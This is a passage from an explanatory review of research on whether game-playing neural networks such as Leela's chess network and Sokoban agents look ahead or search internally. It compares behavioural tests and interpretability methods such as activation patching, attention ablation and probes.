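Two terms built from these components cover most of the evidence on chess and Sokoban. Look-ahead means using represented future moves to choose the present one, and it requires only a single line of moves. Internal search also requires the network to generate alternative continuations, evaluate them and choose its action by comparing them. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela's network uses look-ahead, but they did not test whether it compares different lines. Erik Jenner said in a later podcast interview,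 AXRP's *38.3* (2024), that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree and had to settle for something much broader. The network might work back from an attractive checkmate to the move that prepares it, or it might work forward from each candidate move to what could follow, and the team's experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Patterns that span several moves

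Even look-ahead along one line can be hard to distinguish from elaborate pattern matching. In a chess puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, for example, White moves a knight to g6, giving check to Black's king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

p.b., a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, argues that a network could find the knight move without considering the moves that follow. It might first learn that the move is often good when the king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. At this stage it will sometimes play the move in positions where the combination fails. With more examples it learns the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. It ends up with a multi-move pattern, which is a memorised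 configuration that includes where the pieces will go next.

Such a network needs information about h4, so disrupting its activations for that square would spoil its choice, just as it would in a network that looks ahead. According to p.b., the two networks differ in how they handle cases they have never seen. If no training game contained the bishop's block, a network relying on the pattern would still choose the knight move, while a network that looked ahead would follow the line to the rook check, find the block there, and reject the move.

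Jenner replied that patterns can be more or less general. A network might learn this pattern only for the exact squares, or also for its mirror image with the king on a8. It might learn something broader, that the pawn on h7 cannot safely capture on g6, which would apply to captures by other pieces as well. What it learns about the bishop's block might extend to any checkmate by a rook, then to checkmates by other pieces, and perhaps to trapped queens. Jenner saw no obvious point in this progression where pattern matching ends and look-ahead begins. In p.b.'s view, all of these were still patterns, however broad, whereas look-ahead means following the moves and seeing what is there.

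They also disagreed about a thought experiment in which a network learns to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced checkmate. One type of combination appears in the training examples for moves but not in those for checkmates. A network that looks ahead could play through the moves it predicts and recognise the checkmate at the end, but p.b. expected a pattern matcher to fail. Jenner thought a pattern matcher might also succeed if both outputs drew on the same layers, especially for a narrow type of combination. Success would then be weaker evidence of look-ahead than p.b. supposed, though complete failure would still be evidence against look-ahead.

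This stems from a disagreement about how a network would change if it learned to search. A pattern matcher improves by storing more patterns, while a search algorithm needs much less stored knowledge. So p.b. expected a turning point in training at which the network replaces many of its patterns with a compact algorithm, as happens in some small artificial tasks, and doubted that Leela's network had reached it. Jenner agreed that most of the network's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. But he preferred to think of a spectrum from a literal lookup table to brute-force search with no heuristics, where the amount of storage starts to fall as soon as a network is anything more than a lookup table. He placed Leela's network far from both ends.

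The network's size supports placing it between the two extremes. Its 109 million parameters could not store answers for roughly 10^47 positions. It also could not represent each of the 64 million sequences of six moves, since it has only about 49,000 activations (64 squares times 768 numbers) between one layer and the next. Many kinds of computation lie between these extremes, and "pattern" and "look-ahead" are useful labels for some of them only if the labels lead to different predictions.

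### Five hypotheses

The knight sacrifice can illustrate five accounts of how a network chooses a move. A lookup network has stored this position with the move to play. A network that applies heuristics to the current position chooses the move because the king is cornered and the knight is nearby. A network that has learned multi-move patterns also checks whether h4 is available to the rook, because one of its patterns includes that condition. A network that looks ahead along one line represents the capture and the rook move, and uses the outcome to choose. A network with branching search does this for several lines and compares their outcomes.

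A real network may combine these methods, so the predictions in the table below are tendencies. Accuracy on deeper problems is especially hard to interpret, because a network can pick a good first move without working out the rest of the solution. This concern partly motivated p.b.'s experiment on composed chess problems. The effect of extra computation is easiest to test in networks like the Sokoban one, which can run the same layers repeatedly before acting. Leela's network can't do this because it always makes one fixed pass.

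Experimenters can distinguish look-ahead from stored multi-move patterns by replacing the network's representation of a future move instead of just deleting it. Deleting the information about h4 should impair either kind of network. But if an experimenter could make the network represent a different winning rook move, a network that looks ahead should choose the first move that prepares for it. A network that relies on stored patterns should do this only if the new rook move happens to complete another pattern.

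To test for branching, one could block one of two winning lines and see whether the network switches to the other. Jenner told AXRP that his team had briefly tried something similar on a few puzzles but never turned it into a full experiment. When they intervened on one of two winning first moves, the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they intervened on both, the evaluation fell by more than expected from the separate effects. A network that took the better of two lines would respond this way, but so could one that had learned two separate patterns. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* has since reported evidence that Leela's network considers more than one sequence of moves.

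| Hypothesis | Unfamiliar inputs | Deeper problems | Extra computation | Interventions on represented future moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Fails on any position it has not stored | Depth makes no difference if the answer is stored | No benefit | No future moves to change |
| Heuristics on the present state | Succeeds where familiar features keep their usual meaning | Accuracy depends on how natural the first move looks | Little benefit | No future moves to change |
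| Multi-move patterns | Recognises known patterns in new positions, but misses exceptions absent from training | Accuracy falls when combinations are too long or rare to have been learned | Little benefit | Deleting a move hurts the choice; substituting another rarely redirects it sensibly |
| Look-ahead along one line | Can find new combinations if it predicts the main line correctly | Accuracy falls when the line needs more steps than the network has | Can follow the line further | Deleting a move hurts the choice; substituting another redirects it |
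| Branching search with comparison | Can also handle new combinations with several plausible replies | Accuracy falls as both the length and the number of lines grow | Can examine more or longer lines | Blocking the best line shifts the choice to the next best |

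## Testing by behaviour alone

An investigator who cannot see a network's activations can still choose its inputs and record its outputs. The five hypotheses predict different outputs when a problem gets deeper, when the consequences of an action change, or when the network has more time. None of these tests is conclusive, because a good heuristic can often produce the result expected from search, and a real search can fail to produce it.

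### Deeper problems

Deeper problems require more search. With 20 legal moves per turn, the three moves of a mate in two can be played in 8,000 ways, and the seven moves of a mate in four in about 1.3 billion. A network that searches with limited computation should therefore solve fewer of the deeper problems. When it does find a forced mate, its evaluation should rise to a near-certain win, even if it is far behind in material. In the forum exchange *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, p.b. argued that look-ahead lets a player be very certain even about mating combinations they have never seen. A network that relies on heuristics should find the right move when that move looks natural, whatever the depth, and its evaluation should depend on general features such as material.

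In 2024, p.b. tried this on Leela's network, which outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, as well as a probability for each move. The test used composed chess problems, which are designed to be hard to guess. Their positions look unlike those from real games, so patterns learned from games should help less. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition, removed those with made-up rules, and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White wins easily and the hard part is finding the fastest mate, which Leela was not trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

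Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved deeper mates more often than shallower ones, the opposite of what would be expected from search. Its average win probability was about 40% for the mates it solved, regardless of depth, and about 30% for those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the average fell to zero even for problems the network had solved.

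These two averages allow a rough estimate of how often the network had found the mate in the problems it solved. Suppose it gave a win probability of 100% whenever it had found the mate, and 30%, as in the unsolved problems, whenever it had only guessed the first move. An average of 40% would then mean it had found the mate in one solved problem out of seven. The true share could be lower, because p.b. suspected that the solved and unsolved problems differed in other ways, such as material. It could also be higher, if finding a mate raises the evaluation only part of the way to 100%.

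p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation could not explain a substantial part of the network's success, but accepted that some look-ahead might occasionally contribute. As for the odd effect of depth, p.b. pointed out that the composer of a short problem has few later moves to make it interesting, and so probably prefers a surprising first move. If so, depth in this collection partly measures how natural the first move looks.

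### Natural first moves

Erik Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard. He guessed that Leela's network often did not see the solution and found the first move because it was "heuristically natural", meaning that a player could pick it without seeing why it wins. The low win probabilities would then reflect quite accurately that the network had not found the mate, but they would be little evidence of how it handles problems it can solve.

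Jenner expected the network to get later moves wrong fairly often, even after a correct first move. Scoring the whole solution would catch some of the lucky guesses, but it also makes the success rate fall as solutions get longer. If a network without any look-ahead found each move with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, it would complete 64% of mates in two and 33% of mates in five.

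Jenner and colleagues used a weaker network to filter out puzzles whose first move looks natural. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and discarded every puzzle that a smaller version of Leela's network could solve. In the puzzles they kept, the smaller network gave the correct move a probability of less than 5%. They also discarded puzzles that the full network failed, which left 22,500. A correct first move in one of these is better evidence that the network detected something that isn't obvious.

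p.b. had considered a similar filter and decided against it. It would have selected the puzzles that such networks are bad at, so a poor result for a larger network would have proved little. The filter also changes the mix of puzzles. In 83% of those that Jenner and colleagues kept, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. And a larger network can store more patterns than a smaller one, so it might recognise a sacrifice that the smaller one misses without looking ahead at all.

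A fairer test of depth would include puzzles the full network failed to solve, since a set of only solved puzzles can't show whether accuracy falls. It would compare puzzles of different depths where the weaker network gave the correct move about the same probability. If accuracy still fell with depth, how the first move looks would be a less likely explanation, though the decline could also occur because long combinations are rarer in training.

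Comparing the move with the evaluation also has a weakness, because AlphaZero's policy and value have different training targets and nothing in the loss forces them to agree. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) shows such disagreement in AlphaZero networks trained on noughts and crosses, a four-by-four version of it, and Connect Four, where the correct result of every position is known. A network might therefore look ahead to choose its move without its evaluation reflecting what it found. p.b.'s result is decent evidence that Leela's network had not worked out most of these mates, but weaker evidence about whether the network looks ahead in other positions.

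p.b. also suggested retraining the network on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one of them. A general procedure for looking ahead should carry over, while patterns that assume a resisting opponent should be of little use. Jenner expected the network to learn helpmates faster than an untrained one would, but mostly thanks to knowledge closer to patterns than to search. Fast learning would then fit both views, and p.b. agreed that the result would be hard to interpret.

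### Changing what an action leads to

Psychologists have long had the same problem with animals. In the first half of the twentieth century, Edward Tolman let rats wander through a maze that contained no food. When he later put food at the end, they soon ran to it about as well as rats that had found food there all along. They had evidently learned the layout before they had any reason to use it, which psychologists call latent learning.

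A later test, outcome devaluation, makes something the animal wants less attractive. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes how an animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenters then pair one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and return the animal to the levers, which no longer deliver food. An animal that represents what each lever produces should avoid the lever for the devalued flavour, while one that has only learned how rewarding each lever was in the past should not distinguish between them. Animals usually pass this test early in training, but after long practice they can go on pressing the lever for food they no longer want.

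In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, the corresponding strategies are called model-based and model-free. A model-free learner stores, or caches, a value for each action. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and works out the values when it has to choose, so it is a planner.

Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a room with a reward of 10, and the right door leads to a room with a reward of 6. After enough practice, an agent that caches values has stored 10 for going left and 6 for going right. The experimenter then cuts the left room's reward to 0 and puts the agent directly into that room, so that it learns of the change without walking there from the hall. Back in the hall, the agent's cached values are still 10 and 6, so it goes left. A planner looks ahead through the left door, finds a reward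 of 0, and goes right instead.

But an agent can pass this test without planning. A successor representation stores which states tend to follow from the present one, without the individual steps that connect them. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition, which in simplified notation is

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = s′) ]

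V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

Here s_t is the state after t steps from s, and 1(s_t = s′) equals 1 if that state is s′ and 0 otherwise. M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting in s, with a visit at step t multiplied by γ^t. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the example uses γ = 1. R(s′) is the reward in s′, and V(s) is the resulting value of s.

For the choice to go left, M is 1 for the left room and 0 for the right room. Once the agent has learned that the left room's reward is 0, the value of going left is 1 × 0 + 0 × 6 = 0, and the value of going right is 6. The agent goes right, as the planner does, after one multiplication for each room and no simulated steps.

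The experimenter then restores the rewards to 10 and 6 and swaps the doors' destinations. The agent starts this phase at one door or the other, never in the hall, and learns that the left door now opens into the room worth 6 and the right door into the room worth 10. Back in the hall, a planner connects the first step to the new second step and goes right. An agent that relies on a successor representation goes left and gets 6, because it has not made the whole trip since the swap and its representation for going left still lists the room worth 10.

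| Agent | Left room's reward drops to 0: value of left, right | Choice | Doors swapped: value of left, right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 10, 6 | Left (wrong) | 10, 6 | Left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 0, 6 | Right | 10, 6 | Left (wrong) |
| Planner | 0, 6 | Right | 6, 10 | Right |

The neuroscientist Ida Momennejad and colleagues gave people both tests in 2017. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the same design. Participants saw two sequences of three images, each sequence ending in a reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second image onwards, with the rewards swapped, the final images swapped, or nothing changed. Afterwards, they said which first image they preferred. Among 58 participants, preferences shifted most when the rewards had changed, less when the links between images had changed, and hardly at all when nothing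 had.

Planning alone predicts equal shifts in the two conditions, and a successor representation alone predicts no shift for changed links. Momennejad and colleagues therefore explained the results by a mixture of the two. A second experiment tested whether people simply find links harder to learn than rewards. It changed only a reward, but in a way that made a different second choice the best one. A successor representation built around the old second choice would not account for this change. Participants adapted to it about as poorly as they did to changed links, which counts against the explanation that links are simply harder to learn.

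Passing both tests doesn't establish when the agent worked out its choice. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* discusses a family of algorithms called Dyna, which learn from replayed experiences between decisions. During a break, an agent could replay the walk from the hall to the left room, combine it with the new reward, and replace its cached 10 with 0. It would then choose correctly just by looking up the stored number. Testing the agent immediately after the change leaves less time for this. If the agent is a program, an experimenter could block such updates altogether, but that requires access to more than its behaviour.

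### Habits that look like planning

A devaluation test gives only a few informative choices per subject. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that yields dozens. Each trial of this two-step task begins with a choice between options A and B. Option A leads 70% of the time to state a and otherwise to state b, while B usually leads to b. In either state the participant makes another choice, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

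Trials with a rare transition distinguish a planner from a model-free learner. Suppose both states have a value of 0.5, and a participant chooses A, lands in b by chance, and wins, which raises the value of b to 0.6. For a planner, A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the planner should switch to B. A model-free learner credits the win to A, the option it chose, and should choose A again.

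The 17 participants used a mix of model-free learning and planning. A win made 14 of them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts. In 10 of them, the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that combined the two strategies, the median weight on planning was 39%.

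The task gives participants little reason to plan, however. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds that planning does not improve results in the original task. Akam and colleagues also simulated a version with larger differences between good and bad options, in which the planner won 64.9% of the time and the model-free learner 59.4%. But in this version the usual analysis could make the model-free learner look like a planner, because it compares choices on successive trials, which also depend on how strongly the learner already preferred an option. Adding a term to the analysis corrects for this.

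A more serious problem remains after the correction. In their version of the task, state a gives a reward 80% of the time and b 20% for a block of trials, and then the two switch. A subject could learn the habit of choosing A after a win in a, and B after a win in b. If A leads to b and the subject wins there, the subject then chooses B out of habit, as a planner would, without having to represent where A and B lead. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent with habits of this kind, and another that inferred which state was currently better and made a fixed choice for each. Both looked like planners even in the corrected analysis. They also won more often than simple model-free learners, so a subject with enough practice has good reason to acquire such habits.

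One remedy is to reverse the transitions from time to time, so that A usually leads to b. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses reversals to break the long-run link between the place of the last win and the best first choice. A planner can still do well by updating its model. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* simulates a task in which a cue announces the reversals. With a cue, however, a heavily trained network might need only four habits, one for each combination of cue and winning state. Revaluation is most informative when the subject has not practised that kind of change.

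### Revaluation in artificial agents

To test programs in a similar way, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, introduced Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). An environment has two goals at opposite ends, with rewards of 4 and 2. The agent first trains until it heads for the goal worth 4 from most places. The experimenters then lower this reward to 1 and restart the agent next to that goal, beyond a one-way passage. It can learn about the new reward there but can't visit anywhere else. Finally, it starts from the middle. An ideal planner goes straight to the goal worth 2, while other agents need more training. The regret measures how much more:

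regret = Σ (1 − f_i) · Δ

Here f_i is the share of test runs that reach the better goal at the i-th evaluation, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that scores 0, 0.5 and 1 at three successive evaluations 1,000 steps apart has a regret of 1,500.

In a small grid world, a planner with an accurate model had zero regret, even if it had learned the model slowly. Sarsa, a standard model-free method, had a regret of about 15,000. Van Seijen and colleagues also compared models that predicted different numbers of steps ahead. A five-step model learned a single task faster than a one-step model, but its regret after the change was about 35,000, compared with 1,700 for the one-step model. Like a successor representation, the five-step model predicts where the agent will end up if it keeps behaving as it did in training.

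They then tested MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment instead of receiving the rules. The task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill and, after the change, to stop at the bottom instead. Although MuZero ran 50 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search before every action, its best regret was about 2,200, well below Sarsa's 7,300 but not zero. Increasing the number of simulations to 100 made no substantial difference.

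In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) think part of the reason is MuZero's value network. Training corrects its values only for states the agent visits, so values far from the changed goal remain out of date. A search that stops in one of those states will pass the old value back to the root. Wan and colleagues also turned LoCA into a pass-or-fail test and applied it to two other programs with learned models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, in a task with a simulated arm, and both adapted poorly.

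Wan and colleagues also compared three simple model-based methods that had learned the original task equally well, and only one adapted to the change. It differed from one of the others only in updating the values of randomly chosen states instead of the current state. The two that failed earned less than Sarsa after the change, because they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, while Sarsa kept going to the old goal for a reward of 1. A low score after a change can therefore come from a plan that is only partly up to date.

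A test like this won't work on Leela's network as it stands, because the network's parameters are fixed and its input describes only the board. The nearest equivalent is to add a distant piece that refutes a combination, like the bishop on d2 in p.b.'s example. If the network then chose a different move, that again would not show whether it had followed the line of moves or learned an exception to a pattern.

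### More time to think

Networks with a memory that carries over from one step to the next can be given extra time before they act. The experimenter shows the network the same starting position several times, ignoring the actions it selects, then lets play begin and checks whether it solves more problems than it does without the delay. Guez and colleagues treat a benefit from extra time as a sign of planning, and they expect extra time to matter most when mistakes are irreversible. A rule that needs only one pass over the current position should give the same answer however long it has.

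If each turn offers 20 possible moves, a search that examines every line needs 20 times as long to look one move further ahead, and doubling its time adds less than a quarter of a move. Its gains should therefore shrink as time increases, and the extra time should help most with problems just beyond its previous reach. A selective search can look further ahead for the same effort, so how its gains change with time depends on how well it chooses what to examine.

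But a network can improve with more time without searching. A network that judged a chess position only by counting pieces, one row of the board per step, would improve for eight steps without ever considering a future move. A network may also need a few steps to take in a new position, because its memory starts empty. An experimenter can check for this with problems that need no planning. If a delay helps as much on those as on problems that do need planning, the network is probably still processing the present position.

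Even if a delay helps only on hard problems, the network may be using it to improve a single plan. Sokoban networks solve more puzzles after a delay, as Bush and colleagues confirmed for theirs. But in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit did not track how many positions A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They tentatively concluded that their network does not compare several plans before choosing one, though it might search differently from A\*.

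The result is also ambiguous if a delay doesn't help. A network that was never trained with delays may respond badly to a series of identical inputs, or it may finish its search in the first step and gain nothing from the others.

### What behaviour can rule out

Behaviour can rule out simple explanations. A table of positions from past games could not have found the first move in half of p.b.'s composed problems. If an agent goes right as soon as the left room loses its reward, and has had no chance to replay the trip, it is not relying on cached values alone. If it also copes with swapped doors, a fixed successor representation does not fully explain its behaviour either. Both conclusions assume that the agent has not trained on many similar changes, because such training could have taught it a habit for each.

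Showing that a system searches is much harder. Any finite set of correct answers could come from a large enough collection of patterns. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour. Varied tests make the pattern explanation less plausible, but they can't rule it out, because one broad pattern can cover many positions.

Failure does not show that search is absent either. MuZero searched before every action and still failed to adapt fully, and Sandmann and colleagues report that look-ahead can be present inside Leela's network even when its final move is wrong. The cause may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a program makes mistakes, and an opponent trained to exploit the program can find those mistakes without any theory of how it works. To learn whether a future move represented in the network contributed to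 a particular choice, an investigator has to examine the activations and change them.

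## Testing for future moves inside a chess network

Leela's policy network is a convenient place to look for future moves because it handles each of the 64 squares as a separate unit. Its last step scores a move from the activations of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve. In 2024 they reported that the network represents moves it will make later and uses them to choose its present move, the first finding of this kind.

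The main example is the puzzle in which the first move is knight to g6 and the third is rook to h4, checkmate. A network that responded only to general features of the present board would be unlikely to store anything important on h4, which is empty. If the network looks ahead to the rook move, disturbing its activations for h4 should make it less likely to play the knight move.

### Choosing the positions

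Players can choose many chess moves without calculating, so averaging over ordinary positions could hide any look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore kept only puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network does not. The weaker network has 390,000 parameters, compared with 109 million in Leela's.

The line of play also had to be predictable. Leela's network had to give each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%, and even the weaker network had to give the opponent's reply a high probability. If the opponent had two good replies, the third move would depend on which one the opponent chose, so there would be no single future move to look for.

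Jenner and colleagues set the exact thresholds by looking at a few puzzles, and did not tune them on their experimental results. But they decided to filter out easy puzzles after disappointing results. In their post about the project, Erik Jenner recalls that early effects were noisy and often small, and that discarding the easy puzzles immediately made them cleaner. Filtering is a sensible way to find a mechanism, but the effect sizes apply only to the 2.5% of puzzles that remained.

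### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching measures how much a network's output depends on the information at one place inside it.

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Change the board slightly, so that this move is no longer good. Run the network on the altered board and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but in one layer overwrite one square's activations with those saved from the altered board.
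4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record how far the probability of the correct move falls.

A large fall means that the overwritten activations held information that the network needed and that differed between the two boards. A small fall is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing from that square, duplicated elsewhere in the network, or unaffected by the change to the board.

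The choice of altered board therefore matters a lot. When Jenner and colleagues used another puzzle picked at random, the two boards differed so much that many parts of the network seemed important. They switched to adding a pawn, removing one, or moving another piece to an empty square, which gave a few hundred candidates per puzzle. They kept the changes that pushed Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% without making the weaker network's rating of that move much worse. From these they chose the one that altered the weaker network's probabilities least. Such a change should affect a network that works out the combination but mostly not affect simple heuristics. In the example, the change is on h6, where a piece would block the rook's check from h4 to the king on h8.

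They measured the result in log odds, which for a probability p are

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

In layer 10, overwriting the third move's target square cut the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. A cut of that size would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 13%, or from 90% to about 58%.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. The average effect of these squares was only 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. This is a strict control, because the square is chosen from 61 after their effects are measured. They left out the altered square because it is the only difference in the input, and the first move's target because the network computes the move's score from it. Both squares would matter in any network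 of this design.

The important square also changes from layer to layer. In the example it is h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers, and the averages over all puzzles follow the same order. This is consistent with the network first detecting the altered square, then computing how it affects the rook move, and finally using the result to evaluate the knight move.

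In the podcast episode *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that some puzzles showed no effect at all, even after the filtering. His team could explain many of these away individually, but he conceded that this might not convince readers. The target square of the opponent's reply also had no comparable effect, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. One possibility they mention is that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse.

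### Cutting a single connection

Patching h4 shows that the network depends on what it stores there, but not how that information reaches g6. The squares exchange information through attention. Each of the 15 layers has 24 attention heads. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square takes in from every other square.

Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time and found that head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than the rest. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was for moving information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the example). They describe this as moving information "backward in time".

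They tested the connection with ablation, which removes a component's contribution, here by setting the weight to zero. In over a tenth of the puzzles, removing this one weight, out of about 1.5 million attention weights, lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5, enough to take its probability from 50% down to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, removing the one weight had an effect below 1.5, so the network must often get the information to the first move by another route or do without it.

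A general weakness of ablation is that setting a weight to zero may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so the output may suffer for reasons unrelated to the missing information. The comparison with the other 4,095 weights is some evidence against this explanation, because zeroing them was a far cruder disturbance of the same head and did less harm.

A second ablation tested whether the network computes the effect of the third move. Many heads have weights that resemble the legal moves of one piece. A knight head, for example, connects squares a knight's move apart. By inspecting the weights, Jenner and colleagues found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. In the example, the ablation would block information from leaving h4 through any rook head, except towards d4, where the rook starts. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4, but the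 rook heads could not pass on the move's effect, which is to check the king.

In 60% of the puzzles, this cut the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads of other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. The test covered only puzzles whose solution continues beyond the third move, so that there were later consequences to work out. The result is probably the study's best evidence that the network uses the third move in some way, because the damage depended on the type of piece that would make that move.

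Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on 23,601 solved puzzles and got much the same results. Since they used the same network and built on the original code, the agreement makes a simple error less likely but provides little evidence about other networks.

### Reading the third move with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that an investigator trains to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. Jenner and colleagues trained one to find the third move's target square. It gives each square y a score, which, leaving out a constant, is

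score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1)

Here h_1 is the row of 768 activations for the first move's target square, and h_y is the row for square y. U and V are tables of learned numbers that compress each row to 32 numbers. The dot means multiplying the two compressed rows number by number and adding up the products, so the score is high when the rows match. A standard formula then turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The idea for the probe came from L12H12, which computes part of its attention weights in the same way. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece starts from.

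After training on 70% of the puzzles, the probe used the activations after layer 12 to identify the third move's target square in 92% of the others. Randomly guessing one of the 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, but that baseline is too low because the probe might be solving part of the puzzle itself. The activations also encode the position of the pieces, and a probe can learn from thousands of examples where third moves tend to land.

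Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. This probe reached 15% accuracy. The remaining 77 percentage points of accuracy on Leela's trained network must come from what the network learned in training. Accuracy on the trained network also mostly rises from layer to layer, as it should if the network works out the move over successive layers.

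A probe can find information that the network never uses. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz trained probes that accurately read the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had little direct effect on the network's choice. Jenner told Filan that if the probe had been the only result, he would have been wary of claims about the network's mechanism.

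The next step is to change the activations that the probe reads. Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoiled the network's play, but random changes often had similarly large effects, so this test was uninformative. His team also had no results from a substitution test, which would add a different future move to see whether the network prepared for that move instead.

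### Longer lines

Cruz applied the same three methods to a further 2,200 puzzles with longer solutions of seven moves, the last of which is the player's fourth. To compare similar puzzles, Cruz sorted them by which moves share a target square. In type 112, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, and the third move lands elsewhere. In type 123, all three moves land on different squares.

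The results depend heavily on the type. L12H12 matters most in type 112 and much less in the others, and in types 122 and 123 no single head matters much. In five-move puzzles, L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more when it does not.

Patching the fifth move's target square has a strong effect in type 11223, where the opponent's second reply lands on the square of the third move, but hardly any in type 11233, where the fifth move lands on the square of that reply. The same contrast appears two moves earlier, between types 112 and 122. Head L12H12 can also carry information back from the fifth move when the sequence that activates it comes later in the line. The network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances, which would be odd if it had learned each combination separately.

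The traces of future moves are weaker for moves further ahead. For the seventh move, patching has a small effect, and the probe does only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence at that distance is weak.

### Alternative lines

To test whether the network also compares lines, Cruz looked for puzzles with two plausible lines, A and B. The network had to give each first move a probability of at least 30% and predict the moves that followed with fairly high confidence. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares, and the solution could not be a checkmate. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified.

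Patching the target square of line B's third move often made the network more likely to play line A's first move, and patching A's third-move square often did the same for B. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network weighs the longer-term consequences of alternatives. A network that weighs them should respond this way, but so should many that don't, because the probabilities of all moves must sum to 1. Suppose A and B have 45% each and all other moves share 10%. If patching halves B's weight, the total drops to 0.775, and rescaling raises A to 0.45 / 0.775, or 58%, even though A's own weight hasn't changed. The network may therefore have followed both lines, or it may have matched two stored patterns that each favoured one of the moves.

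A newer Leela network called BT4 shows a similar separation between candidate moves. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified stand-in for each part of the network. Only a few of a stand-in's components, called features, are active at a time. Some features have a clear meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here". In some layers, the stand-ins miss a substantial part of the original's activity. Lin and colleagues then removed features one by one to see which affected a given move.

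In the puzzle with the knight on g6, they found active features for a rook attack on h4 and other features that carried this information to g6. This result agrees with Jenner and colleagues' experiments, which used a different method and a different network, but it comes from a single puzzle.

They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two most likely moves in a position. The average overlap was 7%, or about 13 shared features, and it fell to 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. Removing a feature that supported one move also had little effect on the features supporting the other. BT4 therefore seems to assess its candidate moves in parallel, with little exchange between them before the final scores. This would be consistent with a search limited to a fixed number of layers, but separate stored patterns would also produce it.

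One experiment by Lin and colleagues comes closer to substitution. In a position where White's queen could give checkmate at once by capturing on h7, BT4 gave the winning move a probability of only 28.8%. One feature marks squares that a black rook defends, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. This drop is consistent with the false information, which makes it more informative than damage from a deletion. But the false information was about a defence on the current board, so the experiment does not test look-ahead.

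### Which hypotheses survive

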